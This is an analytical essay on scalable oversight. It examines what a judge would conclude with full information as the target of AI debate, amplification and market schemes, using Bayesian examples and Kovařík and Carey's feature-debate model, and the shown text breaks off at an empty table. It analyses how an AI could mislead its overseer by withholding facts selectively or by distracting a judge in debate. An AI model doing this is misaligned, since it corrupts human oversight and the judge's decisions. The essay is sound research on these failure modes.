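# The judge's full-information posterior as the target of debate, amplification and market-based oversight

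## What the judge would conclude with all the evidence

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Developers train these systems to give answers that earn high ratings from a person, or from a weaker model standing in for one. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is harder when the system has read ten thousand documents and the rater has read only a two-page summary that the system wrote.

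Since 2018, researchers have proposed schemes in which AI systems help the rater, usually called the judge, reach a better verdict. Several describe that verdict in similar terms, as what the judge would conclude after seeing all the relevant evidence.

### A small example

Suppose a security officer must decide whether a software update contains a serious flaw. An AI system has read all the code, but she has read none of it. She knows that about one update in ten has such a flaw, so her prior, the probability she assigns to a flaw before considering the evidence, is 0.1.

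The AI reports that the update handles passwords in an odd way. How far this should move her depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding turns up in flawed updates divided by how often it turns up in sound ones. Say it turns up in 25% of flawed updates and about 4.2% of sound ones, a ratio of 6. Bayes' rule then gives her new odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

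Her prior odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 6 to 9, and her posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 0.4. But the code also contains a safeguard around the password routine. Among updates with the odd routine, the safeguard is less common in flawed ones than in sound ones, with a likelihood ratio of 3/8. Once she learns of it her odds drop to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. (The probabilities, though not the software story, come from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*.)

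Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are often easier to work with because multiplication becomes addition. The officer starts at −2.20, the password finding adds 1.79, the safeguard subtracts 0.98, and she ends at −1.39. The sums are easiest when the pieces of evidence are independent both among flawed updates and among sound ones, because each piece then changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever else she has seen. The safeguard's effect depends on the other evidence. It has no bearing on the risk in updates with ordinary password handling, and it contributes −0.98 only for someone who already knows about the odd routine.

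Suppose the AI mentions the password routine but not the safeguard, and these two findings are all the evidence there is. Four quantities describe the judge's position.

| Quantity | What it rests on | Probability of a flaw | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided belief | Her experience, with no help from the scheme | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| Assisted belief | What the scheme has shown her by the time it ends | 0.4 | −0.41 |
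| Full-information posterior | All the relevant evidence | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| Truth | Whether the update is in fact flawed | 0 or 1 | infinite |

The gap is the distance between the assisted belief and the full-information posterior, here 0.2 in probability or 0.98 in log-odds. The judge error is the distance between the full-information posterior and the truth: 0.2 if the update is sound, 0.8 if it is flawed. (Log-odds are no use for the second distance, because certainty lies infinitely far away on that scale.)

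The two distances can offset each other. If the update is flawed, the officer's half-informed 0.4 is closer to the truth than the 0.2 she would have reached with all the evidence. A scheme can therefore improve a verdict in a particular case without moving the judge closer to what she would conclude with all the evidence.

### The target in its proponents' words

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner. The full tree of arguments and counterarguments is too large to show anyone, but the hope is that a single path through it, chosen by strong opponents, is good evidence of the conclusion the whole tree supports.

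*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. Training the system to reproduce the combined answer then makes it a better assistant in the next round.

Market schemes reward AI systems for supplying information or forecasting opinion, and the judge's own view determines the reward. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a version in which one model predicts the judge's final opinion while a second looks for text that will move the opinion away from the prediction.

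Hubinger writes that once the predictions stop changing, the first model should act as an oracle for what the human will think "after seeing all relevant information". In *Imitative Generalisation*, Barnes (2021) describes a scheme in which people answer questions using notes distilled from a model's training data, and hopes the answers will be close to "how a human would answer if they'd learnt from all the data". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want to model a rater's "most fully informed" score. Their ideal is what the buyer would do "if she were as smart as the AI".

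These phrases do not cover quite the same evidence. Hubinger's takes in every argument that might sway the judge, and Barnes's takes in a training set. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh condition on K, everything the AI system knows that bears on the question. K is the most practical reading, because a system cannot pass on what it does not know. (Whether any of the three fixes a single probability is a further question.)

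Amplification fits the description more loosely. Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* defined the ideal as the answer a person would give after working for a few days with an oracle that answers any other question as the same process would. This gives the person the benefit of far more thinking, but not necessarily more data. Christiano concedes that such a judgement about the exact mass of Mars would be inaccurate unless the person knew enough to work it out or could collect the information in time.

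### Why anyone would defer to it

The officer might ask why she should defer to a probability she does not hold. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a version of this puzzle in 1957, using a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. On the view Ayer was attacking, which treats probability as a logical relation between statements, both figures are correct. Yet anyone would rather base a bet on the second. I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had all produced related arguments before him.

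Good imagines an agent who must choose one of several acts. She can choose now, or she can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Write f(j,k) for what act j contributes to her expected utility through the cases in which result k turns up. If she chooses now, she must pick one act for all the results together. If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result, and so

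$$\max_j \sum_k f(j,k) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_j f(j,k).$$

The right-hand side is never smaller, because she can still choose the same act every time. It is strictly larger unless one act is best whatever she sees. Free evidence therefore never lowers her expected utility under her own prior.

Suppose the officer gains 1 point for installing a sound update, loses 2 for installing a flawed one, and scores nothing for holding one back. She should then install an update whenever the probability of a flaw is below one third. Of 2,400 updates, 240 are flawed. If she knows nothing about the code, she installs them all and scores 1,680. If she learns which 150 have the odd password routine, she holds those back and scores 1,710. If she also learns which of those have the safeguard, she installs the 50 that have both features and scores 1,730. More evidence improves her decisions on average but doesn't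 make every one right, since half of the 100 updates she still holds back are sound.

*Deference done better* (Dorst et al., 2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own. Good's result shows that the officer should defer in this sense to a version of herself who has read the code. An adviser can deserve deference without being perfect. *Local Trust* describes a somewhat overconfident expert whose probabilities one would not adopt as they stand, but would still rather use for the decision than one's own.

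In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow spell out several assumptions that the proof needs. Making the observation must not use up money or time, or close off other opportunities. It must not affect the events that determine whether the acts succeed. The agent must update by Bayes' rule, maximise expected utility, and know beforehand that she will do both. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adds that learning must not change the value of the acts, and gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel, but not after being told who the villain is.

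Finally, the possible observations must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out true and the agent learns which. Ahmed and Salow show how this can fail with an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. An observer who glances at it can place the hand only to within one step either way. If it points at 53, she can narrow it to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Whatever the true position, a glance makes her two-thirds confident in the wrong answer to whether the number is odd or even. On their account she cannot correct for this, because she cannot tell exactly which evidence she has received. If someone offers her bets on odd and even that each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win, she does better not to look, because a glance would lead her to buy the losing bet.

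Two of these assumptions cause trouble in oversight. The first is that obtaining evidence takes no time or effort. The officer cannot read all of K, which is why she needs a scheme. Good's result therefore supports the full-information posterior as a target but does not show how to reach it.

Good's argument also assumes a partition, meaning that the agent learns the answer to a question fixed in advance, whereas a judge often learns whatever an AI system has chosen to show. Suppose a system reports the odd password routine only in the 50 updates where the safeguard is also present, and never mentions the safeguard. An officer who takes each report at face value moves to a probability of 0.4 and holds back those 50 updates, which on balance were worth installing. Her score is 1,660, lower than if she had heard nothing. If she had known how the system chose its reports, she would have moved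 to 0.2 and installed them. Good's argument therefore gives her a reason to defer to her full-information posterior, but no general reason to trust the assisted belief that a scheme leaves her with.

### Truth as the rival target

The officer cares whether the update is flawed, and what she would conclude with all the evidence matters to her only as a guide to that. So it seems natural to train the AI to report the truth directly.

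Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that ground truth lets developers price information with proper scoring rules, which are payments that a forecaster maximises by reporting her honest probability. Without ground truth, developers have to rely on human buyers or evaluators. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks in a similar way. A program can compute the score of a Go game, and people can label images, but feedback on economic policy, such as growth figures, may take years to arrive. In their own scheme, they write, "there is no external objective to guide learning", and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human combines the answers to subquestions.

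Training can only reward what someone can observe at the time. A system that always reports the truth and one that always reports what the judge would conclude from all the evidence differ only when the judge's conclusion would be wrong. In those cases, a reward based on a fully informed judge's verdict favours the second system.

A partial answer key helps somewhat. Developers can train on questions that people can answer, or that an experiment can settle, and hope that accuracy carries over to the rest. Barnes worries that the model may instead learn to give human-like answers to every question, including those where it could give more accurate ones.

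Some theoretical work removes the difference between the two targets by definition. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct, which sets the judge error to zero. The paper's own protocol allows for the human carrying out a check wrongly, and its guarantees depend on how often that happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related criticism of scalable oversight protocols in general, which is that they assume a single person can judge each small subtask correctly. In research, experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some subtasks, such as deciding how much an experiment bears on whether an AI system is scheming.

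In a blunter example of judge error from Christiano's essay, a four-year-old has the oracle and days to think about political economy, but the child's considered judgement would probably be no better than their first reaction. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults are different, because they know to ask how they should approach a question, but he offers this as a hope rather than a result.

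## Whether full information fixes a single answer

The example supplied a prior, two findings with their likelihood ratios, and a judge who could do the arithmetic, which together fixed the officer's full-information posterior at exactly 0.2. Real oversight problems supply few of these, and a different choice of any one can change the answer.

### Which evidence counts

"All the relevant evidence" can mean all of the AI system's knowledge (K), a fixed body of text such as the code and its documentation, or every true fact.

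The most generous reading of "full information" is every true fact, but it is also the least useful. Those facts include whether the update is flawed, so any judge who conditions on all of them assigns probability 1 or 0 to a flaw, whatever her prior, unless she had ruled the truth out in advance. Judge error is then zero by construction, and the target is the same as the truth.

Removing the answer from the list does not help if the officer can work it out from what remains, such as the fact that a certain line of code lets anyone log in without a password. Removing every fact that implies the answer by itself is not enough either, because the remaining facts can imply it together. If the update is flawed, then "the update is flawed or it rained in Oslo yesterday" and "the update is flawed or it did not rain in Oslo yesterday" are both true. Neither statement alone implies that the update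 is flawed, but together they do. A workable restriction has to select the evidence in some other way, for instance by what a person could have gathered before a certain date, and that amounts to naming a body of evidence in advance.

A fixed body of text is easier to specify, since two people can check that they have the same documents. They may still disagree about what the documents show. If the supplier's manual says that the software encrypts passwords, a reader who trusts the supplier will treat this as strong evidence, but a suspicious reader will not. The posterior also depends on how relevant the text is to the question. When the question is about the text itself, as in a reading-comprehension test, anyone who has read it all more or less knows the answer, so the posterior is again close to the truth. If the text has no bearing on the question, the posterior equals the prior.

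The third option is K. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh treat K as a random variable with a particular value k, and ask the AI to supply the information I that achieves

$$\max_I \; \mathbb{E}\left[U^1(I) \mid K = k\right],$$

where U¹(I) is the improvement that I brings to the judge's decision, less its price. They give K itself an infinite price because it would reflect the AI's entire knowledge and capabilities. In their model the judge conditions on what the AI says about a fact, and not on the fact itself. A false report is therefore still evidence, and its weight depends on how often the AI would make it in each case.

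K is less tidy than a set of documents. A language model's knowledge might include only what it can state when someone asks, or also what it could derive after a day of calculation. K also inherits whatever slant the AI's sources had. Suppose ten reviewers have independently examined the update. Five reviews are critical, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five are favourable, each with a ratio of 1/2, so a reader of all ten would stay at the prior of 0.1. Three of the critical reviews never made it into the AI's training data. Conditional on the remaining seven, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 72, a probability of about 0.014. A scheme could close the gap completely and leave the officer far too confident that the update is sound. She could allow for the loss if the AI knew which reviews its developers had left out, but it may well not. (Interested parties who choose what to show her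 can add a slant of their own.)

### Whose prior

Two judges with the same full information K can still have different full-information posteriors, because their priors can differ. If a finding has a likelihood ratio of 20, a judge who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.95, while one who starts at 0.01 ends at 0.17. The finding raises both judges' log-odds by 3.0, so the gap between them stays at 4.6.

More evidence narrows the difference in probability, though not in log-odds. Three independent findings of this strength would raise the probability to 0.9999 for the judge who started at 0.5 and to 0.988 for the sceptic.

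David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two observers with priors P and Q watch the same endless sequence of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. Suppose that P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

$$\sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| \to 0,$$

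where A ranges over all the events that the whole sequence would settle. The observers' largest disagreement about anything still to come shrinks to nothing.

The condition requires more than agreement about which finite sequences of evidence are possible. Suppose one observer is certain that the tosses of a coin are independent and land heads 60% of the time, and another is equally certain that the figure is 40%. Both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible, but only the first thinks the long-run frequency could be 60%, so the condition fails and they never come to agree. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. For any finite body of evidence short of proof, some prior is extreme enough to outweigh it.

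The theorem also does not cover claims that no observation would settle, such as whether an AI system that behaved well in every situation it met would have behaved badly in one that never arose. When the whole sequence of observations would settle a claim, a theorem of Paul Lévy's implies that each observer assigns probability 1 to eventually becoming certain of the right answer. The prior therefore stops affecting the answer in the same cases where unlimited evidence would reveal the truth. When K is limited, the target still depends on the prior.

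Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid the difficulty by assuming that all agents share one prior, an assumption that schemes based on exchanging beliefs also rely on. A judge who shared the AI's prior and learned K would believe exactly what the AI believes, so the AI could give the judge's full-information posterior by reporting its own belief. Without a common prior, the AI's belief and the judge's full-information posterior differ. If the AI started at 0.5 and the judge at 0.01, the finding with a ratio of 20 would move the AI to 0.95, but a system that correctly predicts the judge's full-information posterior would report 0.17.

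### How much thinking

An officer who has read all the code may still not know whether it is flawed. Yet given a precise definition of a flaw, the code may settle the question, because what a program does with a given input follows from its text. Standard probability theory cannot represent her uncertainty about what follows from the code. A coherent probability function assigns 1 to every logical truth and never assigns a statement a lower probability than something that implies it. An ideal Bayesian who knows the code therefore knows everything that follows from it, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. If the code settles whether it is flawed, such a judge will be certain of the answer after conditioning on the code.

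This is especially awkward for debate, because much of what debaters supply is argument, which leads from facts the judge already has to a conclusion she had not drawn. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn that conclusion, so she learns nothing from a valid argument, though she might learn something from a debater's decision to use it. A model with an ideal Bayesian as judge can represent the harm done when an AI withholds a fact, as with the safeguard, but not the help a judge gets from a debater who breaks a long proof into steps.

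*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a way to assign probabilities while the reasoning is still going on. It uses a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so its price on a given day serves as the sentence's probability that day. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more consequences of a set of axioms. Traders may follow any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit them, and the paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices.

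A market of this kind comes to assign a price of about 0.1 to statements that a very distant digit of π is a 7. It does so long before anyone can calculate those digits, provided no fast trader can find a pattern in them. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 even if the prover has not yet reached them. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability function.

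A judge of this type can learn from thinking, as the model of debate required. But the criterion constrains prices only in the long run. A market would still satisfy it if the prices on the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, so it doesn't constrain the officer's verdict after a week. Two markets that satisfy the criterion can also disagree forever about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so the answer again depends on the starting point. The algorithm is far too slow to run on any problem of interest. Debaters also pick the arguments that suit them, whereas the theorem prover eventually reaches every consequence.

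The alternative is to fix the amount of thinking, as Christiano did by giving his imagined person a few days and an oracle. The target then depends on how long the person has and where the arguments come from.

### When a change of opinion counts as learning

A judge who changes her mind after hearing an argument often cannot name any new fact she has learned. It may be unclear whether she has responded to evidence or the speaker has worn her down. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) gives a condition that genuine learning has to meet even when nobody can put what was learned into words.

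The idea goes back to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Even if no statement available to the judge captures what she learned, a richer probability space might contain one, and conditioning on it would take her from her old probabilities to her new ones. For a single change of opinion over finitely many possibilities, such a space exists as long as no possibility goes from probability 0 to a positive probability. This condition is weak, since a judge who jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 meets it whatever caused the jump.

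Huttegger gets a stricter test by considering all the posteriors P₁ to Pₙ that she might have ended with. Conditioning on the true member of some partition could have produced them if and only if her prior is a weighted average of them:

$$P(\omega) = \sum_i B_i\,P_i(\omega) \quad \text{for every possibility } \omega,$$

with weights Bᵢ that are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose the officer starts at 0.1 and would finish a debate at either 0.4 or 0.05, depending on how it went. Weights of 1/7 and 6/7 give an average of 0.1, so the debate could be a source of evidence. If she would finish at either 0.3 or 0.6, no weights will do. Every way the debate could go would raise her probability, and no free choice of evidential propositions can make conditioning behave like that.

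In this form of the test, the weights can take any values that make the average equal the judge's current probability. An older requirement, the reflection principle, sets them equal to her probabilities of ending with each posterior. If she expects half of all such debates to leave her at 0.4 and half at 0.05, her expected posterior is 0.225, although her current probability is 0.1. She should suspect that something other than evidence will raise her probability.

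A person can pass the test without having learned anything, because the extra propositions are a formal device and may not correspond to anything real. An officer would pass if she spun a wheel with seven equal sectors and moved to 0.4 on one of them and to 0.05 on the rest. Huttegger's example is a pair of "anti-expert" posteriors, each of which gives probability 9/10 to the hypothesis that the person holds the other one. Many priors are weighted averages of the two, but anyone who moves to either posterior is badly mistaken about her own opinions.

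The same mathematics shows when two judges could differ only in their information. Huttegger proves that their possible posteriors could have come from a common prior exactly when some probability function is a weighted average of one judge's possible posteriors and also of the other's. If evidence would leave Anna at 0.6 or 0.9 and Ben at 0.1 or 0.4, no such function exists, because the two ranges don't overlap. An even-money bet on the claim would look good to Anna and bad to Ben, whatever either had learned. A scheme that aims at "the" informed judgement would have to choose between their judgements or specify how to combine them.

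### Questions of value

Besides rating claims of fact, judges also decide which of two essays is better or which of two plans a city should adopt. In these cases, the hope is that full information would settle which option the judge prefers. Philosophers have long examined a similar idea as a theory of what is good for a person.

The theory starts from the idea that what is good for someone is what she desires, then corrects for ignorance. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass that she believes contains water but that actually contains bleach. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted only the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. But a fully informed filmgoer has no desire to look up when the film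 starts, because he already knows, even though looking it up would be good for an uninformed one. Peter Railton's 1986 version instead makes the informed self an adviser. Under the definition quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he contemplated his actual situation with full information and without errors of reasoning.

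Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI and to humanity as a whole. In the later formulation on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligent AI would do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. It would act only where their extrapolated wishes largely agree, so it would protect people from destruction but let them choose their own pizza toppings. If the method found no agreement anywhere, the Arbital page would count that as a fault in the method. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 essay obsolete almost at once, because it conflated a procedure for starting such an AI with a description of a good world to live in. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh borrow the term "extrapolated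 volition" for the much smaller case of a single buyer and what one AI knows.

David Velleman objected to Brandt's definition in 1988 that the same facts can reach a person in many ways. A sentence, a graph and a photograph may convey one fact and stir different desires, and the definition needs some reason to favour one of them. Order raises a similar problem, since what someone reads first can colour how she takes the rest. (Experimenters have measured biases of this general kind in the judges of AI debates.)

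The most convincing reply gives up some precision. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, drops the requirement of full information and asks only for accurate information and a fair degree of consistency. Fumagalli draws on Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for whom one option is clearly better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice changes with the framing, it is indeterminate which option is better for her, unless one framing caused her to make a demonstrable mistake about the options. If the amount she would pay for something varies with the framing, an economist can still state upper and lower bounds. A judge's informed verdict could likewise be a range, covering the verdicts she would reach under every reasonable order of presentation. The range would work well for some questions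 but be too wide to be useful for others.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can evaluate certain lives without having lived them. Living one life can also make a person unable to experience another without bias. So Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He argues that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it, and that the process might drive her insane. A person's informed self at 20 may also disagree with her informed self at 50.

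Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer with Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Many versions of the person, each developed along a different path, vote and trade with one another, so no single version has to hold all the experiences at once. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that no member could then compare every life, and that if most of the paths lead to madness, a random selection of members would produce a mad parliament.

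Others doubt Sobel's starting point. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky imagines himself as a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a great idea, and denies that this would be a reason to give it to him. On this view, having lived a life does not guarantee a better judgement of it. Gwern objects in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. A commenter there suggests that if some informed selves recommend life A and others life B, the two lives may be incomparable.

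Finally, Sobel worries that an adviser who is used to perfect knowledge would see her actual self much as people see a future with severe brain damage, and would advise death. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that a parliament may not prevent this. Yudkowsky traces the worry to the human habit of measuring gains and losses from one's present position and weighing losses at least twice as much as gains. This habit produces inconsistent choices, so any method of extrapolation would have to remove it anyway.

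Connie Rosati pressed the problem of incompatible experiences further in a 1995 paper. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the problem by contrasting two choices. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves one's tastes unchanged, but only a certain sort of person can appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and only a certain sort can appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one.

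Norlin replies that Rosati's argument shows that such an adviser is puzzling but not that one is impossible. He adds that Rosati might accept an account in which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. The information needs some limit in any case. Fumagalli cites Sarch's objection that the theory becomes unilluminating if the adviser's information includes the true theory of welfare. The same problem arises when a judge's evidence includes every true fact.

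Rosati's other objection is that the informed self may lack authority. Norlin's example is a woman who upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand how the friends feel, her informed self needs an empathy that she may lack, so she may not care what her informed self wants. Don Loeb argued in the same year as Rosati that a fully informed counterpart would be too different from the actual person for its motivations, even those it has on her behalf, to bear on her good. But Shemmer reports that Rosati herself allows that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better view in the first place. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals, including ideals about what kind of person to be, as part of what motivates her now, which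 makes an informed self who shares those ideals less alien to her.

Shemmer sets these objections aside and raises another. The adviser has to adjust her own desires to suit the actual person, and Railton gives no standard for the adjustment. Requiring benevolence would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the theory is meant to define. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and who then wants the actual self to convert as well. He proposes excluding any advice that the actual self could not, even in principle, reasonably accept, though he thinks the resulting notion of well-being differs from the ordinary one. The example raises a different problem for an oversight scheme, since two equally informed and rational judges could disagree in such a case and no further evidence would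 resolve their disagreement.

How much this matters depends on what the informed verdict is used for. In a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch observes that someone who wants to know the time has a reason to keep her watch in good order, because the time is independent of the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and she would have no such reason. A scheme that uses the informed verdict as a guide to something independent can tolerate some errors and some indeterminate verdicts. Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend extrapolated volition this way, arguing that a definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out what is valuable only has to be accurate enough. This defence doesn't apply to theories of oversight in which the human's judgement defines the correct answer.

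### When the target is well defined

A definition can be exact even if nobody can compute the answer. Yudkowsky's comment uses chess as an example. "Make good moves" is too vague to program. A search through every continuation to the end of the game defines the best move exactly, and programs can approximate that search even though no computer can finish it. Until someone fills in the details, "what the officer would conclude from all the evidence" is more like "make good moves".

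For a question of fact, the details to specify are a body of evidence that someone can define without reference to the answer, a prior that includes likelihoods for that evidence, and an amount of thinking. For example, the judge might read the code and the ten reviews in a set order, start from a probability of 0.1, and have a week to think. She must also treat what she reads as evidence, which at a minimum means she cannot expect beforehand that it will move her in a particular direction. For a question of value, her preference must also stay the same across the reasonable ways of informing her, and she must still recognise the informed preference as an answer to her own concerns.

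If some of this is left unspecified, the target is a range. Suppose the officer cannot say whether her prior is 0.05, 0.2 or something in between. The password finding and the safeguard have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.25, so her full-information posterior lies between 0.11 and 0.36. A scheme that leaves her at 0.4 has a gap of at least 0.04. A scheme that leaves her at 0.3 could have a gap of anywhere from zero to almost 0.2, and no experiment can determine the gap until she settles on a prior.

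## Debate as the selective disclosure of facts

The gap between the judge's belief after a debate and her full-information posterior is easiest to study in a toy model that fixes in advance the evidence, the prior and how the judge updates her beliefs. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduces such a model, called feature debate. Anyone who knows the facts in the model can compute the gap exactly.

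### Two debaters who see everything

A world in this model is an endless list of facts w₁, w₂ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function f of those facts, also between 0 and 1. Two debaters see the whole list. Each commits to an answer, a₁ or a₂, and a coin toss decides who argues first. They then take turns, revealing one fact per turn, until each has revealed N. The judge knows how probable every world was at the start, and she ends by reporting f̂, the average value of f across the worlds that fit what she has seen. Debater 1 scores

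$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and debater 2 scores the negative of this, so each wants the judge's final belief to land near its own answer and far from the other's.

The debaters cannot lie about a fact. Kovařík and Carey justify this by letting the judge check one fact for herself. If a debater lied, its opponent would point to the lie and the judge would check and penalise it. A judge who saw the whole list would report f(w), so the gap is the distance between f(w) and the answer the debate produces. (The facts settle the question here, so f(w) is also the truth.)

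The debater with the higher answer tries to push the judge's belief up, and the other tries to push it down. If the first of these starts and both play perfectly, the judge ends at

$$\hat f_N^{\uparrow\downarrow} = \max_{i_1}\min_{i_2}\cdots\max_{i_{2N-1}}\min_{i_{2N}} \hat f(w_{i_1},\dots,w_{i_{2N}}).$$

If the other debater starts, the maxima and minima swap places. This gives a number f̂↓↑ that is never lower than the first, because it helps to choose after seeing the opponent's choice. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between these two numbers. The true value f(w) need not lie in that range, and when it doesn't, a debater that gives the true answer can expect to lose to one that answers from within the range. The largest error possible under optimal play is the distance from f(w) to the farther end of the range.

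If f depends on at most N facts, both ends of the range equal f(w), because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts by itself and nothing its opponent reveals can undo that. With N+1 relevant facts, this is no longer guaranteed. In the worst world the error can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds.

### Questions that defeat the debaters

Debate can fail when the claim is a conjunction. Suppose an update is sound only if each of its 40 modules is sound, and in fact they all are. The debater arguing that it is sound has to go through all 40, while its opponent can fill its turns with irrelevant facts. If the debate stops after 39 rounds, with one module left, the judge's final probability that the update is sound is just her prior for that module, whether that is 0.5 or 0.01. The worst-case proof uses an extreme version of this, with conditions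 to which the judge gives probability zero until she sees them met. The best answer for both debaters is then 0, although the true answer is 1.

Parity is even harder. In a chain of 40 multiplications, pairs of sign errors cancel out, so the result has the right sign only if the number of errors is even. If each step has a 50% chance of containing a sign error, a judge who has seen 39 steps still assigns probability 0.5 to the sign being right. With 39 rounds, neither debater can reveal all 40 steps alone, and either can refuse to help the other. Both answer 0.5 and are wrong by 0.5 in every world, so the average error is 1/2.

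With a more lopsided prior, the judge's belief swings back and forth instead. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 1% chance of a sign error, and all ten contain one. The judge starts with a probability of 0.09 that the result has the wrong sign. The first error a debater reveals raises this to 0.92, the second lowers it to 0.07, and the third raises it to 0.93. She is confident every time, and the debater with the last turn wins as long as one step remains to be revealed.

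A dishonest debater can use up the honest debater's turns with distracting evidence. Kovařík and Carey multiply f by a factor that equals 0 if a certain rare problem is present without its equally rare remedy, and 1 otherwise. Before anyone speaks, the factor makes no difference to the judge's expectation. If the world contains both the problem and the remedy, a dishonest debater can reveal the problem, which drops the judge's estimate to 0, and the honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the remedy. A question can contain many such pairs, or a single problem that takes k facts to explain away.

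The swinging judge suggested a test for failing debates. If both answers lie in the optimal range, the debater who argues second gains |a₁ − a₂|. Call the width of the range δ. The truth must be at least δ/2 from one of its ends, so a wide range means that optimal play allows a large error. Developers could therefore run a debate in both orders and distrust it if the result changes much. Passing the test proves little, though. In the conjunction and parity examples that establish the error bounds, both ends of the range coincide, so the order of speaking makes no difference at all, and yet the errors are enormous. (Kovařík and Carey add that real debates may favour whoever speaks first, because of anchoring.)

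Debates degrade more gently when no single fact can matter too much. In one variant, each turn reveals one binary digit of a fact, and each fact can influence the answer at most half as much as the one before. The worst-case error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/2^√N, so it becomes small long before the judge has seen everything.

### When the evidence is independent

Many decisions are mostly a matter of weighing pros and cons. To model this, suppose that the question is whether some claim is true, and that the facts are independent given the answer, so their effects on the judge's log-odds add up. A fact's strength is the size of its effect.

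The facts need not settle the claim in this version, so f(w) now stands for the full-information posterior and may differ from the truth.

The facts fall into three piles: those for the claim, those against it, and those with no bearing on it. Each debater reveals the strongest facts on its own side and turns to irrelevant ones if it runs out. Write E⁺ for the total strength of all the facts in favour and E⁺ₙ for that of the N strongest, with E⁻ and E⁻ₙ for the facts against. If the judge's prior log-odds are p₀, then

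$$\text{assisted belief} = p_0 + E^+_N - E^-_N, \qquad \text{full-information posterior} = p_0 + E^+ - E^-.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gap, with a sign to show its direction:

$$\text{gap} = (E^+ - E^+_N) - (E^- - E^-_N).$$

This gap is the undisclosed evidence for the claim minus the undisclosed evidence against it. It does not depend on the order of speaking, so the last-mover test cannot detect it either.

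In an invented case with an even prior, the facts in favour have strengths 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the facts against have strengths 1.5 and 1.5. The totals are 5 and 3, so a judge who saw all eight facts would have log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88.

| Rounds | Shown for | Shown against | Judge's log-odds | Judge's probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
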